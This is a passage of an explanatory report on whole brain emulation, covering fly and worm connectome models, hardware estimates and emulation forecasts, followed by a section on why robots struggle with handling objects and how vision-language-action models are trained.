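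*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay from Preserving Hope, points out that Eon did not simulate the ventral nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord. In a real fly, the cord's roughly 15,000 neurons turn a command such as "go forward" into coordinated steps. Eon's simulated body could already walk and groom, so a short script (groom if dusty, eat if touching sugar, otherwise walk) could have produced much the same video.

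Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, showed how little such a video can prove. Bing Wen Brunton posted the work in response to Eon's video, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. The team built an artificial neural network from the connectome of the worm *C. elegans* and trained a second network to translate its activity into the leg movements of a virtual fly. The virtual fly walked, although a real fly controls its legs with more motor neurons than the worm has neurons of any kind, according to *Муха на экране*, an article in the Russian science newspaper Troitsky Variant. Because a trained translator can make a virtual fly walk using a worm's connectome, lifelike walking is no evidence that the brain model behind it is correct.

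Two accuracy figures, 91% and 95%, also circulated with the video. Troitsky Variant traced the 91% to the 2024 paper, where it describes only feeding and grooming predictions. The 95% appeared in Eon's announcements but not in that paper. It might come from the screen of 106 cell types, but that is a guess. By mid-October 2026, Eon had published no peer-reviewed paper on the demonstration.

Andregg replied that uploading comes in levels and isn't all or nothing. Preserving Hope answers that, by that standard, the 2024 brain model was already a partial upload before Eon worked with it. This objection seems right. Eon usefully closed the loop between a brain model and a body, but "upload" implies that the fly's whole repertoire was transferred, and Eon itself says its results don't prove that the repertoire could be recovered from structure alone.

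### Scrambling the wires

A better test of whether the wiring matters is to scramble it and see what changes. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, using a newer map that covers both the brain and the nerve cord of one female fly. They put the map's 172,433 neurons into the equations above, kept all the 2024 values, and connected the network to the same virtual body through fixed rules with no training.

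The virtual flies searched nine arenas for 32 odour sources hidden behind walls. They reached 95% of the sources with the real wiring, but only 18% when the connections were shuffled so that each neuron kept its number of connections but had different partners. A random walk at the same speed reached 7%. The researchers also recorded the leg commands from successful runs and replayed them from a slightly different starting direction with the senses switched off. The flies then reached only 2%, so the successful runs had depended on what the flies smelled and saw along the way.

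This shows that not every network would work, but the wiring's contribution was narrow. One of the fixed rules sets the direction of each turn by comparing the odour on the left and right. The network only supplies a number, the valence, that makes the fly approach or avoid the odour. In a smaller arena, the researchers deleted the mushroom body, the brain region that produces this number, and the flies found none of the three sources. When they then set the valence by hand to a fixed value, the flies found all three in every run. A single constant could therefore replace most of what the network contributed to this task.

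Tests outside the body were more demanding. Minnick and colleagues chose 15 pathways with known functions and set the criteria for success in advance, and seven pathways passed. A pathway generally worked if it supplied at least 2% of its target's input synapses.

Several failures had clear causes. In a real fly, a large neuron called the giant fibre triggers an escape jump, partly through electrical links called gap junctions, which the images tend to miss. The model's giant fibre couldn't activate the jump muscle's motor neuron until the researchers added a connection to stand in for those links. The model's steering neurons also turned the silent fly the wrong way. In a real fly, they slow the legs on one side, but they can't do this if the neurons controlling those legs are already inactive.

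Odours were a bigger problem. In a living fly, 5–10% of the mushroom body's main cells respond to an odour, but in the model 68% did, and they kept firing after the odour had gone. The researchers had to cut one class of synapse to 15% of its strength to reduce this activity. Without that correction, simulated flies trained to avoid an odour learned just as well when the odour was absent, so they had not associated anything with it.

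### Billions of neurons, with shortcuts

The fly models run on ordinary computers. Shiu and colleagues needed about five minutes on one processor thread to simulate one second of activity.

At the other extreme, the Fudan University simulation of 86 billion neurons used 14,000 GPUs, the chips that also run most AI models. It ran at 1/120 of real time, according to Asimov Press, so its five minutes of brain activity would have taken about ten hours. Its wiring was estimated from an MRI scan and included only about 600 synapses per neuron. The run therefore showed that a computer can simulate that many neurons, but not that the network resembled anybody's brain.

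A 2025 project on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku used fewer neurons and modelled each in more detail. It simulated a mouse cortex with nearly 10 million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions, including the branches of individual cells, according to SciTechDaily. Each neuron had about 2,600 synapses on average, but the model had only a seventh of the neurons in a mouse brain. The wiring came from general databases of cell types and connections, because nobody has mapped the whole cortex of a single mouse. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, who worked on the project, called it "a technical milestone".

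How much hardware would a human brain need? Zanichelli and colleagues, whose co-authors include Arkhipov and Shiu, estimate that each mouse neuron needs 0.3–4 million FLOP/s (arithmetic operations per second) and 15–30 kilobytes of memory. Multiplying by 86 billion gives:

- Arithmetic: 86 × 10⁹ × (0.3 to 4) × 10⁶ ≈ 2.6 × 10¹⁶ to 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s
- Memory: 86 × 10⁹ × (15 to 30) kilobytes ≈ 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, or 1,300 to 2,600 terabytes

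This assumes that a human neuron takes the same amount of computation to simulate as a mouse neuron, with as many synapses and the same simple structure of one to five compartments.

Fugaku can already do the arithmetic, since it performs more than 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, which is above the top of the range. Memory is a bigger obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues say that a single Blackwell Ultra GPU could do the arithmetic for a whole mouse brain, at about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, but it holds only 288 gigabytes and the mouse brain needs 1–2 terabytes. At that speed, the arithmetic for a human brain would take about 260 to 3,400 GPUs, but holding the brain in memory would take 4,500 to 9,000.

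A simulated integrate-and-fire neuron has only two changing numbers, so nearly all its memory holds the list of its synapses. Each time the neuron fires, the computer must look up thousands of entries in that list and do a small calculation for each, so processors would spend much of their time waiting for data.

The interconnect, the network that joins the chips, adds another delay. Two connected neurons may be on different chips, and the signal between them has to arrive on time. In the fly model, a signal takes 1.8 milliseconds to pass from one neuron to the next, so to run in real time, thousands of chips would have to exchange spikes hundreds of times a second, each waiting for the slowest message. Zanichelli and colleagues don't estimate this delay, because it depends on the machine and on a connectome that nobody has.

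The estimate could also be far too low. If a faithful copy needs 5,000 compartments per neuron instead of five, the highest estimate of the arithmetic required would rise roughly a thousandfold, beyond the capacity of any existing machine.

A brain emulation could run slowly and still count as one. At Fudan's speed, one year of experience would take 120 years, which might be acceptable to someone who only wants to survive but wouldn't produce faster thinkers. For simple neurons, though, hardware looks like a matter of money and engineering. The missing information about how the neurons behave is a more basic problem.

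### Why the map doesn't settle the behaviour

This missing information is the structure-to-function gap. Recordings of living neurons can help fill it, but very different models may match the same recordings.

In the fly equations, for example, a neuron might have synapses that each have an effect of 0.275 millivolts and a threshold 7 millivolts above rest. If both numbers were doubled, the neuron would fire at exactly the same moments, whatever spikes arrived, so no recording of spikes could distinguish the two versions.

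The difference would matter if something changed only one of the numbers. If a hormone lowered both thresholds by 5 millivolts, the first neuron would need only 2 millivolts to fire, while the second would still need 9. Two emulations that passed the same tests under calm conditions could therefore behave quite differently under stress.

A similar problem affects connections. If neurons A and B always fire together, A may be driving B, or a third neuron may be driving both. Watching them for longer may not reveal which, particularly if the animal keeps doing the same things.

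Researchers can separate these explanations with perturbation experiments. They can use light to activate A alone and see whether B follows, or silence A and see whether B stops. Injecting a known current through an electrode could also distinguish the neurons with the 7- and 14-millivolt thresholds. Zanichelli and colleagues want experimenters to perturb neurons systematically and produce an "effectome", a map of how strongly each neuron influences the others.

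The connectome still narrows the possibilities a great deal. In 2024, Lappalainen and colleagues published the visual model that Eon borrowed. They kept the fly's measured connections fixed and adjusted the unknown values until the network could detect motion. The model then predicted the activity of real neurons that had not been used in the fitting, and matched data from about 25 independent studies, according to Troitsky Variant. This worked for a system with a well-understood task, but nobody could name a comparable task for most of the human cortex.

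### The worm that still isn't finished

A connectome is not enough to emulate an animal. Researchers have had the wiring diagram of *C. elegans* since 1986, and a laptop can simulate its roughly 300 neurons, but no one has emulated the worm.

White and his colleagues assembled that first map from parts of five worms, including a larva and a male. Later work found that up to 40–50% of synaptic connections can differ between worms of the same age and sex, and nobody knows how much this matters for a model.

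OpenWorm, a volunteer project launched in 2011, set out to simulate the whole worm, from ion channels to crawling. Researchers had recorded electrical properties for only a small subset of the worm's ion channels, so the project had to infer others from different species. Its model could produce basic movement, but in the version its developers described in 2018, the simulated neurons sent signals to the body without receiving sensory feedback from it.

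BAAIWorm, published in 2024, closed that loop. It models 136 of the worm's neurons, using compartments less than 2 micrometres long and 14 types of ion channel, and places them in a virtual body with 96 muscles. The virtual worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical, much as a real one does. But the team could check only five neurons individually against electrical recordings. They estimated the others by grouping cells with similar functions, and had a computer adjust the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings. They didn't strictly require each synapse to match the chemical its neuron is known to release, so the fitted worm may be one of many that would have matched the recordings equally well.

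Simeon and colleagues, also in 2024, left out the biology and trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. These networks could predict activity for up to about 20 seconds. If the team's scaling trend held, predicting about two minutes would require recordings from some 8,400 worms. Even a network that did this would be a simulation, because its internal parts would not correspond to the worm's.

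The worm has been hard to model partly because few of its neurons spike, so the integrate-and-fire rule fits them poorly. Its genes also encode more than 300 neuropeptides, and according to Zanichelli and colleagues, no existing worm model accounts for them. Its body bends constantly, which makes it hard to track individual neurons during recording.

Emulating the human brain's 86 billion neurons doesn't seem hopeless, even though work on the worm's 300 has taken four decades. The worm's connectome arrived nearly twenty years before anyone could control its neurons with light, and fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. The fly's brain has hundreds of times as many neurons as the worm's, yet a much cruder model made good predictions about it, which suggests that the number of neurons is a poor guide to difficulty. But the worm's case shows that even decades with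 a complete wiring map don't produce an emulation unless somebody also measures what the cells do.

In 2023 Haspel and colleagues proposed systematically stimulating the worm's neurons until they knew how each one responds to its inputs. They expected this to take thousands of hours of experiments. If emulation failed with complete data on so small an animal, the case for emulating larger brains would be much weaker.

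### What would count as a validated emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues define a "minimal brain emulation" by the least a model must include to count as an emulation. The table compares the model of the fly's brain and nerve cord with their criteria.

| Property | Minimal brain emulation | Fly model of Minnick and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Complete connectome with verified synapses | Nearly complete, but with many undetected synapses |
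| Extent | Roughly the whole body's nervous system | Brain and nerve cord |
| Cell types | Diverse, possibly including non-neuronal cells | Excitatory or inhibitory |
| Plasticity | Connections that strengthen, weaken, grow and disappear | One class of synapse that can weaken |
| Neurons | Several compartments | Single points |
| Neuromodulation | Interacting chemical systems with feedback | None, apart from an imposed training signal |
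| Timing | Microseconds or faster | Fast enough to follow spikes |

No existing model of any animal meets all seven criteria, but some of the criteria may turn out to be unnecessary. For example, nobody has shown that an emulation needs microsecond timing. The only way to find out which features are needed is to build models with and without each one and compare them with the animal.

A model that met the criteria would still be only a candidate. Zanichelli and colleagues treat its accuracy as a separate question. A convincing test would use data not used to build the model. Researchers would record an animal's neural activity, map the same animal's brain, and check whether the model predicted recordings they had held back. They would also test the model in unfamiliar situations, and compare the effects of silencing or activating the same neurons in the model and in living animals. The digital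 sphinx could pass a test of walking, but it would fail a test that required matching its individual neurons to the fly's.

Sandberg and Bostrom's softer standard requires only that the copy differ from the original brain by no more than the brain's own noise. Researchers could measure that noise by giving the same animal the same stimulus many times and seeing how much its responses vary.

These tests can be done on a worm or a fly, but most cannot be done on a person. Nobody can record all of a human brain's neurons, so there would be little activity to compare with the copy's. Family and friends could ask the copy about private memories, and correct answers would be good evidence if they appeared nowhere else, but this would check only a tiny part of a life. The scan would also have destroyed the original brain, so nobody could stimulate one of its neurons and compare the copy's response.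 Trust in a human emulation would have to rest largely on the same method having already passed these tests in animals.

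## How long might a human emulation take?

Forecasts for the first human brain emulation range from the 2030s to the 22nd century. Forecasters disagree about how fast technology improves and which technologies to count.

### One trend at a time

The simplest way to estimate a date is to extrapolate one steadily growing quantity until it reaches the level of a human brain. The futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted that by 2020 computers would be powerful enough to simulate a human brain. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) considers this prediction met, adds that imaging of living brains is improving, and concludes that emulation is likely in the 2030s or 2040s. *A future timeline* treats the numbers of neurons per chip and neurons recorded as exponential trends, and assumes that the technology doubles every eighteen months, or grows tenfold every five years.

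The date depends heavily on which trend the forecaster picks. The supercomputer Fugaku can already do the arithmetic for a human brain of simple model neurons, so on that measure the date has passed. The price of mapping a neuron's wiring fell about 165-fold between 1986 and the mid-2020s. A $1 billion human connectome would require a further 8,600-fold drop, which would come around 2090 at the same pace. Recording neural activity would take longer. According to Asimov Press, the number of measurements researchers can take from neurons each second has grown about a thousandfold in 40 years, or one doubling every four years. A complete recording of a human brain would need about 17 trillion measurements a second, against roughly a million now. Reaching that rate would take another 24 doublings, or until about 2120, if the physics of living tissue allowed it at all.

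### The slowest requirement sets the date

An emulation can run only when its last requirement is in place. Suppose there are three requirements (computing, scanning and knowledge of how neurons behave) and each has a 50% chance of being ready by a certain year. If they are independent, the chance that all three are ready is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%.

For even odds of an emulation by that year, each requirement would need a 79% chance. With ten requirements, each would need 93%.

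The requirements are probably not independent, because a large increase in funding or a very capable AI could advance all of them together. Suppose that with probability c some shared cause makes the three succeed or fail as one, and that otherwise they are independent. Then

P(all three ready) = 0.5c + 0.125(1 − c).

If c is 0.5, the chance rises to about 31%. If c is 1, it reaches its maximum of 50%. Correlation also raises the chance that none of the three is ready, from 12.5% to about 31% when c is 0.5.

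A real emulation project would have far more than three requirements. In *Will We Hit a Wall?*, Alstott (2014) describes a network of prerequisite technologies and argues that most forecasts consider only a fraction of them. If one of the neglected technologies develops slowly, it can delay all the others, and it may be hard to identify in advance.

In expansion microscopy, for example, somebody who tracked only the speed of microscopes would see rapid progress and could overlook the unsolved problem of expanding large pieces of brain without distorting them. If solving that problem takes 25 years and building fast enough microscopes takes 10, halving the time spent on microscopes would not make the scan happen any sooner, while each year cut from the expansion problem would bring it a year closer. This is why Alstott wants researchers to look for bottlenecks early and work on those first.

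Alstott also argues that bottlenecks can be predicted from noisy forecasts. This is plausible when the forecast dates are far apart. If every estimate could be wrong by up to ten years, a technology expected in 2070 would still arrive after one expected in 2040. But no forecast can include a requirement that nobody has thought of, and biologists may still discover new ones.

### Sandberg's model

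Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, built this "slowest requirement" rule into a computer model. A Monte Carlo model draws a random value for each uncertain quantity, works out the result, and repeats the process many times to see how the results spread. Each of Sandberg's 100,000 runs went through these steps:

1. Choose how much biological detail an emulation needs, most often something close to a detailed model of neurons' electrical behaviour. This determines the computing power required.
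2. Choose a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely.
3. Choose a future for computer prices, by fitting an S-shaped curve to a random resampling of historical data. The curve eventually levels off, because physics limits how far computers can improve. Computing is ready when the budget buys enough power.
4. Choose a year in the next 30 when serious research on scanning whole brains begins. Scanning succeeds about ten years later on average, with a standard deviation of ten years.
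5. Choose when neuroscientists can turn a scan into a working model. This counts from the same starting year, but with a standard deviation of 30 years.
6. Take the latest of the three dates.

Half of the runs that produced an emulation did so by 2064. The middle half fell between 2053 and 2080, and only 2.4% came before 2040. Computing was the last requirement met in 56% of cases, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

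In a further 20% of runs, computing levelled off too soon and no emulation arrived. Including those runs, the chance of an emulation by 2064 was 40%. Sandberg also assumed that neuroscientists would eventually learn to interpret a scan, because he saw no way to estimate the probability that they wouldn't. Later writers have left out these conditions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports "approximately 50 percent probability" of emulation by 2064 and wrongly credits the figure to Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap.

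The result depends heavily on how one draws the curve for computing. With a different set of historical prices, the median moved to 2059, but 51% of runs never reached an emulation. An exponential curve that never levels off delayed the median by half a century, to 2115, because it followed the slower long-run trend and missed a speed-up after 2000. Sandberg advised taking the predictions with "a great deal of salt", since they mostly combine his own guesses.

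Knowing the order in which the required technologies will arrive may be more useful than knowing the date of the first human emulation. If sufficient computing power arrives last, people will get plenty of warning, because researchers will emulate small animals first and then have to wait for more powerful computers. If the neuroscience arrives last, the breakthrough could follow decades of apparent stagnation, and computers might by then be powerful enough to run many emulations at once.

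### How the assumptions have aged

| Sandberg's assumption in 2014 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Computing is usually the last requirement | Existing machines can do the arithmetic for simple neurons, though detailed ones might need a thousand times more |
| Memory will be sufficient many years before processing power | For mammalian brains, memory and the links between chips are the main hardware limits |
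| The computer costs at most $1 billion, and scanning has no budget limit | Imaging a human brain at current prices would cost hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Work on brain-scale scanning begins by 2044 | A US programme aims to scan a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 |
| Neuroscientists will learn to turn a scan into a model, at a very uncertain date | No animal has been fully emulated, including the 300-neuron worm |

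The US National Institutes of Health runs the programme in the table and also wants the infrastructure for a complete mouse connectome in place by 2033. Whether the programme counts as Sandberg's "research start" is a matter of judgement. If it does not, and the start is equally likely to fall in any year from now to 2044, the average start date moves from 2029 to 2035.

Cheaper computing moves the model's forecast earlier, while the slow start and the cost of scanning move it later. The median might not change much, but hardware would be the bottleneck in fewer of the model's runs, and neuroscience and scanning would be the bottleneck in more. That makes the forecast less certain, because Sandberg considered neuroscience the hardest part to estimate.

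### What researchers expect now

Max Schons, who led the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, wrote in a 2026 Asimov Press essay that the first human brain emulation would probably come "in the next few decades" rather than the next few years. He had found the idea absurd in 2023 but changed his mind after a year of research.

*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports the largest survey, in which 312 neuroscientists answered questions between August and October 2024 about how the brain stores long-term memories. Of these, 33 had published on the physical traces of memory, and 279 had contributed to a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. Respondents also estimated the year by which "there will have existed a whole brain emulation" of at least one worm, one mouse and one human, giving separate years for 10%, 50% and 90% confidence.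 The table shows the median answers alongside Schons's estimates.

| Brain | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident | Schons's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 | No separate date, but 3–8 years for a brain of under a million neurons, such as a fly's |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 | 2030s, or up to ten years later |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later |

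The two dates for a human emulation differ partly because they refer to different things. In the survey, an emulation had to behave indistinguishably from the particular brain it copied. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, built from many people's data, without any one person's memories or personality. He calls a faithful transfer of identity "yet another step up the speculation ladder". For his dates, he also assumes optimistic budgets and success with a small animal first. The late 2040s therefore looks more like an early limit for uploading than a central estimate.

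The survey has weaknesses. Only 12.1% of the memory specialists and 7.3% of the conference group responded, and about a quarter of those didn't finish. But the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, which makes it less likely that emulation enthusiasts were overrepresented. Respondents had to round their answers to a list of years that jumped from 2095 to 2125 to 2150, so "2125" could mean any date from about 2110 to 2137. The survey also closed before Google Research published PATHFINDER, its automatic proofreading program.

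The respondents were unsure whether a preserved brain contains enough information for an emulation. Most (70.5%) agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of connections and their strengths. But the median respondent gave a 40% chance that an emulation reproducing an individual's memories could be made from a structural map of that individual's brain plus recordings from other members of the species. With recordings from the same brain, the median estimate rose to 62%. Some respondents called their own answers "wild speculation" in the comments.

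People who work on preserving the dead for possible revival are more hopeful. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) polled 22 of them in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*. On average, the respondents gave a 62% chance that emulation would ever be technically able to revive people preserved by 2025. Their optimism is weak evidence because they chose this field and some have a financial interest in it.

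### People and money

According to Zanichelli and colleagues, fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 do if everyone in overlapping areas of neuroscience, hardware and software is counted. In a field this small, one well-funded project could change the forecasts.

Emulation research also receives little money. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives a rough guess of the low tens of millions of dollars a year. Schons thinks about $100 million would pay for a serious attempt at emulating an insect or a young fish, and $1 billion for the first convincing mouse emulation. If these figures are right, the mouse alone would take several decades of funding at the present rate.

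More money would not speed up the work in proportion, because much of the expertise takes years of hands-on training, but it could change how the work is organised. Academic laboratories tend to run separate projects, whereas an emulation needs recording, scanning and modelling of the same animal. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest giving the job to start-ups and to non-profits set up to solve a single engineering problem. One team has spent more than $10 million since 2019 on recording and mapping the same larval zebrafish, though Schons expects later datasets of this kind to cost much less.

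### How much could AI speed things up?

Many specialists expect AI to take over nearly all proofreading soon. It could also write simulation software, fit models to recordings and choose the experiments that would best distinguish between rival models, none of which requires waiting for tissue. But Schons doubts that such gains will multiply across a process with dozens of interdependent steps, because chemistry and physics limit the speed of many of them.

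Suppose a 20-year emulation programme consists of ten years of analysis and modelling and ten years of preparing tissue, imaging it and observing animals. If AI makes the analysis and modelling ten times faster, the programme still takes 11 years. Even infinitely fast analysis would only bring it down to ten. To shorten it further, AI would have to reduce the number of physical experiments or invent quicker ways of doing them, which it might well do.

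*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates how long the physical work would take if superintelligent AI were available from the start.

| Step | What AI could speed up | What would still take time | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning how neurons respond and change | Choosing experiments, fitting models, simulating molecules | Growing neurons in the laboratory, 1–3 months per batch | 3–12 months |
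| Testing the method on a mouse | Tracing the wiring, finding errors in the copy | Scanning the brain, observing living mice | 2–4 months |
| Scanning a human brain | Tracing and proofreading | Fixing, expanding, staining and imaging the tissue | 2–4 months |

The steps mostly have to happen in order, so the estimates add up to 7–20 months. The post gives about six months as a very optimistic total, assuming some $10 billion of equipment and success at the first attempt, but says the work could easily take more than a year.

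These figures are rough. The author wrote the post with help from Anthropic's Claude model, which produced most of the appendices. The appendices contain at least one large error, giving the width of a one-millimetre block of brain after sixteen-fold expansion as about 16 centimetres instead of 1.6 centimetres.

The estimate for the human scan looks particularly short. By the post's calculation, scanning a human brain in one year would take about 16,000 microscopes, with a combination of fast optics and high-resolution tissue preparation that nobody has yet demonstrated. A three-month scan would take about 64,000. Manufacturers make a few hundred suitable microscopes a year, so building 64,000 at the current rate would take more than a century. New factories could do it much faster, but they would take time to build.

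Testing may be harder to shorten than scanning. Most existing brain models keep their connections fixed, so they can't learn. According to the post, a copy of that kind would probably behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes. To make one that lasts longer, researchers need to know how synapses change over hours, days and weeks. Scanning destroys the brain, so each animal shows only one moment of this process, and researchers have to let other animals live longer to see later ones. If they found they had not recorded an important molecule, they would have to start again with new animals, and a person whose brain had already been scanned could not be scanned again.

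## Why is ordinary physical work hard for robots?

People still do much of the work behind a brain emulation by hand, from staining tissue to looking after animals. The same is true of work in mines, kitchens and chip factories, so machines can't expand without human help until robots can handle objects about as well as people.

At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, the robot Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's record, according to Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* (2026). But robots at the same games struggled to hammer nails, according to Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids' rapid progress* (2026). A runner mainly has to control its own body, while hammering also means controlling a hammer and a nail. Brian Machado, who runs the robotics company Bracket Bot, told the newsletter Understanding AI (2026)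 that dancing is simpler than most tasks because "the floor doesn't do anything".

### From camera images to motor commands

The leading robots for household and complex factory tasks run on large neural networks called vision-language-action models. The network takes in images from the robot's cameras, the current positions of its joints and a written instruction, such as "fold the shirt". It outputs the robot's next movements, often as joint angles. The motors carry out these movements, the cameras take new images, and the cycle repeats.

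Training typically has four stages:

1. Engineers take a model that has already learned from text and images on the web, so it can recognise a teapot and connect it with water.
2. They train it on recordings of robots doing many different tasks.
3. They fine-tune it, which means training it further on demonstrations of the particular task they want.
4. They may then let the robot practise and learn from trial and error.

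Many of the demonstrations come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely while a computer records the cameras and joints. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, explains how a model learns from these recordings. Given the images and joint positions at one moment, it predicts the robot's next action. The training program compares this prediction with what the person made the robot do, and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. In its simplest form, training minimises the average of

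(a − π(o, s, l))²

over all the recorded moments. Here o stands for the camera images, s for the state of the joints, l for the instruction and a for the person's action, while π(o, s, l) is the model's prediction. This is behavioural cloning.

The formula doesn't measure whether the shirt ended up folded, so a robot can imitate people closely and still fail. If its gripper drifts a centimetre from the path people usually took, the cameras show a scene that the recordings barely cover. The next prediction is likely to be worse, and the gripper may drift further.

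In reinforcement learning, a robot learns by trial and error. It attempts a task many times, and the training program makes the actions that led to success more likely. But if the robot never succeeds, there is nothing to reinforce. Understanding AI describes a 2017 experiment in which researchers tried to teach a simulated robot to hammer a nail. The robot didn't learn when it was rewarded only for completing the task. With extra rewards for partial progress, it learned in 50 hours, but its technique was awkward. With 25 human demonstrations to start from, it learned in about six hours and hammered better.

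Some of the best robots have no sense of touch. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it in months*, the roboticist Benjie Holson explained that he visited the startup Physical Intelligence and learned that its robots have no force sensors. A camera on the wrist films the rubber fingers and the object they hold, and the model infers the force from how much both bend. When the robot spreads peanut butter, for example, the camera shows the knife pressing into the bread. Holson had thought such tasks would require force sensors.

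### Why running is easier than handling objects

A running robot mostly touches the ground, which is hard and stays still. A robot that handles objects might have to pick up a pillow, a bag of crisps or a glass of water, and each reacts differently. Handling objects also takes more accuracy. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), an assessment published by the research organisation Epoch AI, points out that a robot can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it grasps a glass.

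The same differences affect how useful a simulator is. In 2025 the robotics company Figure described how it taught a humanoid to walk by having a virtual copy of the robot try millions of times, with automatic feedback after each attempt. The simulator produced years of practice in a few hours, and the resulting model worked on the real robot. Companies also vary the simulated ground, so that a real floor is likely to resemble something from training. Another company, Skild, trained a model for the equivalent of 1,000 years, and the model could still control a four-legged robot after engineers sawed the robot's legs in half.

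Even for movement, training in a simulator prepares a robot only for situations the simulator includes. Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, calls this the "blind gymnast" problem, according to Hindustan Times. The robot performs a practised routine well until it meets an unexpected kerb or a small child. At the Beijing games, most of the robots in one day's 100-metre races crashed into the padded wall at the end, Scientific American reported. One robot adapted well enough to play tennis against a person, so the problem isn't impossible to solve.

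The sim-to-real gap is the loss of performance when a robot trained in a simulator is used in the real world. It is harder to close for tasks that involve handling objects. The simulated hammering robot learned an awkward grip partly because the simulator modelled friction imperfectly. That grip would probably have failed with a real hammer.

Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI tried to close the gap between simulation and reality by training a model on widely varied simulations. They generated 5,704 hours of simulated handling in 94,200 virtual environments, and the resulting model could make a real robot put an apple on a plate. But they limited the work to rigid objects and objects with moving joints, which simulators model well enough. They left tight insertions, cloth, rope, food and liquids for later. Much of the work in a kitchen, hospital or laboratory involves at least one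 of these.

### The Humanoid Olympics

In September 2025 Holson published the Humanoid Olympics, a list of 15 household tasks that he thought were just beyond what robots could do. Most would be easy for an eight-year-old. The tasks included opening several kinds of door, making a peanut butter sandwich and peeling an orange, and he expected it to be a year or more before robots could do the hardest. Three and a half months later, Physical Intelligence announced that it had done most of the tasks.

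The company's own account, Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), describes 10 successes:

- going through a self-closing door
- turning a sock inside out
- folding an inside-out T-shirt
- using a key
- making a peanut butter sandwich
- cleaning a window
- picking up imitation dog mess with a bag
- washing a greasy pan
- cleaning peanut butter off the robot's fingers
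- wiping a counter

Scientific American gives the total as 11, perhaps because it includes the orange. The company doesn't count the orange because its robot broke the rules by peeling it with a metal tool. The company also changed Holson's key task slightly, so that its robot picked the key up from a table instead of taking it from a person.

Physical Intelligence reports that the robot had an average success rate of 52% and completed 72% of the average task. Understanding AI adds that the robot took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all the tasks. Rivière and Denain give a wider range, from 2.5 times as long for a peanut butter sandwich to about 20 times for an inside-out T-shirt.

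The sock task alone took 176 successful demonstrations, according to Understanding AI. According to both sources, this came to about eight hours of data, an average of nearly three minutes per demonstration. Most of the other tasks needed less than nine hours of data each.

These results are impressive, but they don't show that a robot could do the same chores in someone's home. Physical Intelligence says the work was not a focused research project and that it hadn't done everything possible to raise the success rate, so its methods could probably achieve a higher rate than 52%. But Holson warns that the robot might fail with a different sock, table or lighting.

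In January 2026 Holson published 15 harder tasks. *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics* allows robots ten times as long as a person takes, which gives them 46 minutes to put on a duvet cover. Several tasks, such as catching a thrown egg or hammering a nail, need speed as well as precision. More than seven months later, Understanding AI knew of no solution to any of the 15, and no claim of one had come to light by early December 2026.

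### From one sock to any sock

A robot that can turn only one particular sock inside out has little economic value. When a single task is worth a great deal of effort to automate, conventional machines can usually do it already. The remaining work involves objects and places that keep changing.

In May 2026 a reporter from Understanding AI watched a robot made by the Chinese company Galbot take boxes of medicine off a warehouse shelf. The robot needed about 40 seconds per box, though Galbot says newer installations are twice as fast. Galbot also had to train the robot to pick up each product the warehouse added.

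The table shows how results varied between tasks in February 2026, according to Rivière and Denain.

| Task | Success rate | Speed compared with a person | Success with new objects or places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking and moving varied goods in warehouses | Above 99%, from interviews with roboticists | Similar or faster | Many kinds of object, but in a controlled setting |
| Folding napkins for 24 hours | 99.4% | About 60% | Several new locations |
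| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 95% | About a fifth for simple items | 50 new items in a new home |
| Sorting packages for an hour | Over 95% | About a quarter | Not shown |
| Threading shoelaces | 83% | About a fifth | Not shown |
| Assembling flat-pack furniture | Not measured, since robots have done only fragments | Not measured | Not shown |

Holson estimates that each step towards generalisation takes about ten times as much data as the last. If so, a sock-handling skill that takes eight hours of data to learn on one table might need 80 hours to work on any table, 800 to work with any sock as well, and 8,000 to work in any home. Collecting that much data for every chore would be impractical for a company.

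Tenfold may be too pessimistic, though, because different chores can share data. Physical Intelligence trained one model on data from about 104 homes, and it tidied bedrooms in new homes almost as well as a model trained in those homes. If each chore needs only a small addition to a large shared collection, the effort needed per chore could fall quickly as the collection grows.

### Where could the data come from?

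Language models had a head start because people had already written an enormous amount of text. Potter cites an estimate of 300 trillion usable tokens (pieces of words). The largest open dataset of robots performing tasks, ABC-130K, contains 3,500 hours, which is less than two years of one person's full-time work. Companies' private datasets are probably larger, but no collection of robot data is comparable to the web.

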